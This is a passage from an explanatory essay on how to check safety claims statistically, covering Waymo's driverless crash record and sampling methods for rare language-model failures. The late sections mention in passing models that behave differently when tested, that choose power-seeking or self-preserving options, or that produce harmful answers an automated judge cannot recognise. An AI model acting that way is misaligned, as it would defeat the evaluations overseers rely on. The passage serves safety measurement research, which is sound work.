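There seems to be no good count of how often safety claims have been wrong. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect to ever fail because of a given kind of software fault. They also proposed counting the approved systems that have never failed in this way. Ten years later, Bishop and colleagues were still calling for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims had been wrong, and how badly.

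Known cases show how large the errors can be. The 787's batteries vented smoke about 400 times as often as Boeing had estimated. In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle's software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. But these cases, like Crawford's, are not a representative sample.

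By the 3/r rule, it would take about 300 comparable claims, all of which had held up, to support the view that no more than one accepted claim in 100 is badly wrong. Smaller errors would be harder to find, because a system several times worse than claimed can still have a clean record. Counting as wrong only the claims that accidents have exposed would therefore make safety analyses look more reliable than they are.

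Ariane 5 also shows the danger of setting qH too low. An assessor who cannot rule out that the system is certain to fail has to set qH to 1. The bound for the first flight is then one in 100, even if the assessor is 99% confident in a claim of one in a billion.

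## The road record of self-driving cars

Driverless taxis have an unusually large public safety record for a system that depends on machine learning, and it can be compared with the record of human drivers. The usual target, being safer than human drivers, is also much easier to check than an airliner's target. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a large fleet can drive enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower.

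In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to this target. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to cover

ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that its own rate is lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

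Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, covered almost that distance by running a taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of how to price insurance when such cars move into new areas, gives a total of 170.7 million miles for the end of 2025. The fleet therefore added nearly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

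### What the mileage can settle

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
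|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 13 | 288 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 1.06 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |

Chance cannot explain any of these differences. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report. But even if 30 more crashes had caused serious injuries, its rate would still be well below that of human drivers.

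Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo does not report them separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The last row of the table includes deaths, so at most three of Waymo's confirmed crashes were fatal. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. If that death counts against Waymo, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A second death would raise it to about 580 million.

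However, the human figure of 1.09 is too strict for this purpose because it counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles collided. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its cars are in has to use the per-car rate for human drivers too.

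Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provide the data for such a rate. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in four of Waymo's areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The chance of no more than one would be 1.8%, of no more than two 6%, and of no more than three 15%. By the one-in-twenty convention, the record supports a lower rate than human drivers' if only one of Waymo's crashes was fatal, but not if two or three were. (The comparison is rough, because the human data are older and leave out Atlanta.)

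Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it would avoid many fatal human mistakes. But because humans caused all the crashes in the sample, the simulations cannot show how often the software would cause a fatal crash.

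### Choosing the human baseline

Waymo cites an estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

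Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. This matters a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 of this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because the lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and dense city districts have more crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human rates differ by little more than the correction for unreported crashes.

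Comparing Waymo's full count of injury crashes with the lower human rates still gives Waymo about 53% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across the four cities for which both exist. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because only Waymo's count includes crashes that nobody reported to the police. The choice of baseline therefore greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not eliminate it.

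A baseline other than the human average might be more demanding, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than average does not make a car "safe". Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance data to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models. Compared with all drivers, it had 88% and 92% fewer.

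### Who does the counting

Teoh and colleagues made the most thorough independent count. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even very minor collisions, so the three researchers read operators' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

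That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. The rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles.

The sample was too small to show a clear difference from human drivers for every type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval just includes the possibility of no difference. Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but this is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record has since provided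 better evidence, with nine crashes that injured cyclists by June 2026, compared with the 65 expected for human drivers.

The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues confidently judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they ruled out. Together, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. They had thought their count erred on the high side because the first figure was only 68%. Applying all three percentages to driverless Waymos gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, which would still be 59% below the human rate.

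The study is also not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much the wording matters by having a language model classify crashes from those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. It also classified 240 of 512 crashes with a named police agency as not worth reporting, nearly always because the description did not mention the police.

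Operators can leave major facts out of their crash reports. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on Cruise for failing to report the crash fully.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons. About half of the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang compared crashes above a severity threshold and found that someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty self-driving car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with human drivers. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the difference between self-driving and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and its advantage on airbag crashes is as large as on injuries. That is good evidence about crash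 frequency, but it does not show how badly passengers would be hurt.

### New software and new cities

All of Waymo's totals combine miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each for a useful comparison. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far. But the next passenger will ride with the current software, and most of the recorded miles come from older versions.

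If every update reset the count of miles, no version could pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because a fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 16 months without a software change or a death. Discarding all the old miles would be too strict, though, because most updates leave much of the system's behaviour unchanged.

Conservative Bayesian methods let an assessor count some of the old miles if there is reason to think the update did no harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a related method that combines earlier experience with the assessor's initial confidence that the software has no faults. This method is most useful soon after an update, when the new version has driven few miles. With either method, the evidence for the new version can be no stronger than the reasons for thinking that the old miles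 still apply.

A remaining doubt matters less here than it does in aviation, because the target is less strict. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that an update leaves the rate of serious crashes at 0.011 per million miles, but fears that otherwise it could be ten times the human rate. The two-part bound is

0.99 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 2.14 ≈ 0.032

serious crashes per million miles. The doubt triples the expected rate, but the result is still less than a sixth of the human rate.

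The evidence is also weaker for new cities. Waymo has had no confirmed serious-injury crash in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so the clean record strongly supports a lower rate. In Atlanta, they would have had only about two, and Waymo would have a 15% chance of having none even if it were no safer. Confidence about Atlanta therefore depends on assuming that its roads resemble those of the cities where Waymo has operated longer. The record provides little evidence about driving in snow or on freeways, because none of the five cities gets much snow and the comparison excludes freeways.

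The road record provides even less evidence about other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 whose reports listed no human operator of any kind, and 455 of the 456 were Waymo's.

### Stopped school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Crash rates don't include these violations unless they cause a collision.

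NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to software that Waymo began using on 20 August 2025. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after another Waymo car passed a bus in Georgia as children were getting off. The agency judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

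Waymo replaced the software between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in early December. The company believed its changes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin school officials had already identified at least three more illegal passes since the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The NTSB later opened its own investigation, which included an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

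The fleet drove roughly 22 million miles between the August release and the start of the replacement in November. At Waymo's usual rate, that distance would produce about 0.24 serious crashes, so even if the rate had tripled, the crash data probably would not have shown it. The illegal passes were much more frequent than any resulting injuries and gave an earlier warning, like the precursor events that nuclear engineers study.

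The case also shows the risk of assuming that a car is at least as safe after an update as before. The August release may have left most driving unchanged or improved it, but according to the recall report, it also introduced this defect. Every car running the software had the same defect, so the cars' encounters with school buses were not independent trials. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can substantially change the conclusions of a conservative assessment.

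### One failure rate or many

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation. Their method applies to one component at a time, such as the part of the software that detects pedestrians. Engineers choose the conditions that might affect the component and treat each combination as a situation. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The engineers update each estimate only with evidence from its own situation. If they aren't sure which situation the car was in, they divide the evidence among the possibilities.

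The method also records how little is known about each situation. After n observations, the uncertainty is

u = W / (n + W),

where W is usually 2 for a simple choice between success and failure. Two observations leave an uncertainty of 0.5, and 998 leave 0.002. A component might therefore have a low overall failure rate and almost no evidence for rainy nights. To get an overall figure, engineers weight each situation's estimate by how often they expect the situation to occur.

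Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector trained on driving images. By estimating the failure probability separately for each situation, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. But the method assumes the failure probability stays roughly constant within each situation. It also needs far more data as engineers add conditions, because 20 yes-or-no conditions give more than a million situations.

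An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of failure, as with the railway signal that wrongly shows "stop" or "go". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, published in August 2026, considers a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and fails to intervene when it should twice. A coarse log would show only four errors, or one in 12,500 decisions. But if the car needed an intervention in only 100 of those decisions, the monitor missed one in 50 of them, a far more worrying rate than the overall one.

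According to the paper, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from coarse data. Better logs help, but deciding what counts as an error can still be hard. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may not have been necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how well they model the car and the other road users.

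Errors around school buses are easier to identify, since passing a bus with its stop arm out is illegal whether or not a child is nearby. An operator could count every encounter with a stopped bus and every illegal pass. By the 3/r rule, the operator would need about 3,000 representative encounters without an illegal pass to support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. It would have to restart the count after any update that might affect how the car responds to buses.

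## Sampling methods for rare language-model failures

Waymo's fleet took years to drive 271 million miles, but people send language models billions of queries every day. A failure can therefore be far too rare to appear in testing but still happen daily after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance per query. At a million queries a day, it would occur about once a day. By the 3/r rule, supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take three million answers with no harmful ones. Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

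Language models are easier to test than reactors or cars in one respect, because anyone with full access to a model can calculate the probability that it will give a particular answer. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the exact probability of the whole answer, because each one already takes account of the tokens before it. Researchers have used this to estimate the probabilities of failures they would almost never see by running the model normally.

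### Rare inputs, unlucky answers and more queries

A failure may be rare because few people send the input that causes it. It may also be rare because the model usually handles that input well and fails only occasionally, by chance. If p(x) is the share of queries that are x, and f(x) is the chance that the answer to x is a failure, the overall failure probability is

P = Σ p(x) f(x).

Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and one in 10,000 answers to those queries is harmful. Then one answer in 100 million overall is harmful. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers, while a service that gets two billion queries a day would produce about 20 a day. More queries also bring more unusual inputs, including some that are more likely to cause a failure than any the testers tried.

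Testers who look at only one answer per query can't see how much a model's answers vary by chance. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They first generated a single answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random. A separate model, the judge, classified the answers as harmful or not.

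| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

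### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and it still can't measure a probability much below one in 10,000. Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a distribution in which it is common, then reweighting the results. If testers draw k answers x₁ to x_k from a sampling model, the estimate is

P ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the model being tested, and q(x) is its probability under the sampling model.

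In an invented example, a model can give a harmful answer either at once or after first refusing. Together the two have a probability of one in 10,000, so 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of including neither. The table compares two possible sampling models:

| Harmful answer | Model being tested | Good sampling model | Weight | Poor sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
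| At once | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| After first refusing | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 90 |

With the good sampling model, about 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct, and its standard error is about 4.5% of that value.

The poor sampling model also gives about 250 harmful answers, but they are almost certainly all of the first kind. The estimate is then 250 × 0.00002 / 500 = 0.00001, ten times too low. About one run in 2,000 would include an answer of the second kind, and its weight of 90 would raise the estimate to 0.18, which is 1,800 times too high. The average over many runs would still be correct, but the estimate from any single run would be far off.

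A typical run would not reveal the mistake. The harmful answers all have the same weight, the calculated standard error is still about 4.5%, and a second run would probably give a similar estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that testers cannot use the weights they have observed to certify that the sampling model covers the kinds of failure they haven't observed. A probabilistic risk assessment has the same problem when it omits a scenario.

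### From single tokens to harmful answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, began work on this problem in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They removed chance variation by always taking the most probable next token, so rarity came entirely from the inputs. These were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They estimated the probability that one particular token would come next.

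Researchers ran three tiny models on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and picked tokens that came next with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. The reference values for the rarest tokens were rough, because an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, give or take two.

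Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The main competing method split the model's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. It paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This gain relies on the two parts being independent, just as multiplying the failure probabilities of two backup generators relies on the generators failing independently.

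Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling, because it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But anyone who treats the hash as random can easily work out the probability.

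Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, with the query held fixed. They sampled from an altered copy of the tested model that gave harmful answers more often. They blended the copy's token probabilities with the original's, so every answer the original could give remained possible, though perhaps too unlikely to turn up in a sample. They could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and most of their estimates agreed with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on 20 leading questions each.

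The comparison can't confirm much smaller probabilities, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out queries that produced no harmful answers among the 10,000 ordinary ones. That was reasonable, since there was nothing to compare, but importance sampling is most needed for those queries.

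### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

To check estimates for rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens and, at each step, gives the word "sorceress" a probability of one in 50 million. Adding the 50 probabilities gives an estimate of one in a million from a single text, even though the word will almost certainly not appear in it. Averaging such sums over many texts, counting only the steps up to the word's first appearance, estimates the probability that the word appears at all. For the rarest events in 50-token texts, this method gave reference values with a standard error below 1%. Counting occurrences instead would have required about 100 billion texts to get within 10% for a one-in-a-billion event.

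They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. For sampling, they retrained a copy of the original model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original's probabilities. On GPT-2, 60 of the events had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 texts per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, so about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true value. With an error of that size, the true probability of an event estimated at one in 100 million could be as high as one in seven million.

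Retraining took another 38,400 texts per event. For 50-token texts and probabilities between one in ten million and one in 100 million, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 texts after training, compared with 92 million by ordinary sampling. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing than ordinary sampling.

The probabilities of more complicated events were harder to estimate. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest efficiency gain was 11-fold, and ordinary sampling was more efficient for the more common combinations. Estimates for Gemma-2 required about four times as many texts as those for GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy on comparable events.

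These events also made the retraining easier to guide, because the probability of the target word shows how close a text is to containing it. An agent may give no such signal before it deletes an important database. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic failures lack reference probabilities precise enough to test an estimator.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which doesn't require training a sampling model. It explores possible texts by making successive changes and using a score to accept or reject each one. The paper's experiments measured qualities such as the readability of short stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on the events they were studying, it accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even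 with 38% more computing than Yang and colleagues' method used.

### How to score an estimate

Squared relative error is a misleading measure for comparing these methods because it penalizes large overestimates far more than large underestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores 81 and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801, but an estimate that is too low can never score more than 1, even if it is zero. A method that always returned zero could therefore beat one that was usually about right but occasionally far too high.

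Wu and Hilton's measure has the opposite bias. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

r − ln r − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more suits a safety test, but an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. To deal with this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using a curve fitted to the known probabilities.

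Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. Like Wu and Hilton's measure, it gives an honest estimate the best expected score.

The best method depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own estimator did best on two of the three tiny models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the method that treats two parts of the model's state as independent could do best, because it tends to overestimate. They conclude that a method that errs on the high side may suit an audit for catastrophic failures, but may not suit an application in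 which false alarms are a serious problem. A tester who knows that a method usually overestimates could also correct for the bias, but only if it is similar for the events being tested.

### Small changes in wording

An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the failure probability when someone words the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the tested models into complying. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording.

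For Phi-4, one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated five in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer. The rewording most likely to get one had a chance of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28%.

These pairs exaggerate the typical effect, because each compares the original with the worst of 25 rewordings. The smallest estimates are also far below anything the researchers could check. But ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

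The average failure probability over a set of wordings can depend almost entirely on one of them. If people used the original gender question and its 25 rewordings equally often, and only the worst wording ever got a harmful answer, the overall probability would be about one in 17,000. That is more than ten million times the estimate for the original question alone.

### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

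Jones and colleagues try to predict what will happen when the number of queries grows. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour, then forecast how high that probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple rule. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst of n queries, then for large n

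−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−b),

where c and b are constants that they estimate from the ten worst test queries. With b about 0.3, for instance, the exponent of the probability halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A thousand queries with one answer each would probably show nothing wrong in this example, although the rule predicts trouble at 100,000.

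To test the rule, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how bad the worst of another 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all set sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the worst ten.

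Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but covers only one of many ways to give the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. They also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were more accurate, but a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

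The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 test queries.

The researchers tested the rule on at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and always drew both sets of queries from the same source. They expect the rule to extend to billions of queries, but that would be a much longer extrapolation than any they checked, and it would still rest on the ten worst queries in the test. Real users also change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model learn from its refusals.

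Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast without assuming a particular curve. If a share F of test queries have a harmful-answer probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries reaches it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can make good predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for new kinds of request.

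### Models available only through an interface

Companies usually keep their strongest models' internal workings private, so outside testers can send queries but cannot calculate exact probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' answers to estimate how often rare failures occur. It studies answers that run to at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves endlessly. Such answers waste computing power and can be recognised without a judge.

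Their method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 randomly generated prompts. A tenth produced answers of at least 878 tokens. They made random changes to those prompts, keeping only versions whose answers stayed above that length, until they again had 1,000. A tenth of the new set reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

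0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.00034,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, in which ordinary sampling would have been expected to find only one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

Eshra and colleagues built each prompt by drawing 40 tokens from a model's vocabulary with a fixed random procedure, and the prompts didn't have to make sense. Changing which model supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. For example, one Nvidia model gave overlong answers to 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

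The researchers compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs of their method agreed with ordinary sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases covered. A stepwise search can also miss a failure that arises suddenly, for example when one prompt produces a 20,000-token answer but every similar prompt produces a short one.

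### Errors by the automated judge

Nobody can read millions of answers, so most tests for harmful content rely on another model to judge them. The judge has the same role as the oracle in software testing, and its mistakes limit what the test can show. If the true failure probability is P, and the judge misses a share m of failures and wrongly flags a share a of harmless answers, the measured probability is

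P(1 − m) + (1 − P)a.

If a failure has a probability of one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would make the estimated probability about 100 times too high.

Such a judge would have a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 10,000 harmless answers to one query. Angell and colleagues' figure of 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore reliable only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low. The same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If it were equally prone to false alarms on every model, they could account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points. But it might make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's.

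The smallest estimates require an even more accurate judge. An estimated harmful-answer probability of five in a trillion can be right only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than five in a trillion ordinary refusals, and no test has come close to showing that a judge is this accurate.

False alarms are fairly easy to correct, since people can reread the few answers that the judge flags. Misses are harder to correct because they are hidden among all the answers the judge passes. An altered model can help here too, by producing many harmful answers for people to label. If the judge caught all of 300 representative harmful answers, the 3/r rule would support a miss rate below 1%. That result would not cover kinds of harm absent from the 300, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge cannot recognise.

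### From an estimate to a claim about a product

Researchers have verified estimates of the probability of a specified event under a fixed distribution of inputs, sometimes using a given judge to decide whether the event occurred. For single words in short texts by GPT-2, the evidence supports estimates down to about one in a billion, usually to within a factor of 15. For harmful answers from small open models, it supports estimates only down to about one in 10,000. None of these estimates covers failures that nobody has specified or a model that behaves differently when tested.

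A developer also needs realistic inputs. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI has estimated how often its models misbehave in conversations that resemble real use, but the estimates are less precise when the behaviour is very rare. The methods that can estimate much smaller probabilities have so far used artificial inputs or a fixed query.

The two-part bound described earlier can allow for this gap. Suppose a developer estimates that one answer in 100 million is harmful, and an assessor is 99% confident that the inputs, the judge and the sampling model were all adequate. If the assessor thinks the probability could otherwise be as high as one in 10,000, the bound is

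0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, about 100 times the developer's estimate.

Unlike a reactor manufacturer, the developer could check the estimate soon after release. At two billion queries a day, a rate of one in 100 million would mean about 20 harmful answers on the first day, and a rate of one in a million would mean 2,000. Finding them would be difficult, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000 would raise 20,000 false alarms that day. People would have to read a large sample of the flagged answers to tell the two rates apart.

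## Risk models of advanced AI and what can test them

Someone has to define which outputs count as failures before testers can estimate how often a language model fails. Governments and AI companies also want to know how likely advanced AI is to contribute to a disaster, for example by helping criminals shut down a power grid. That likelihood depends on attackers, victims and defences as well as on the model, so researchers have turned to the scenario analysis that engineers developed for nuclear reactors.

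### Adapting PRA to general-purpose AI

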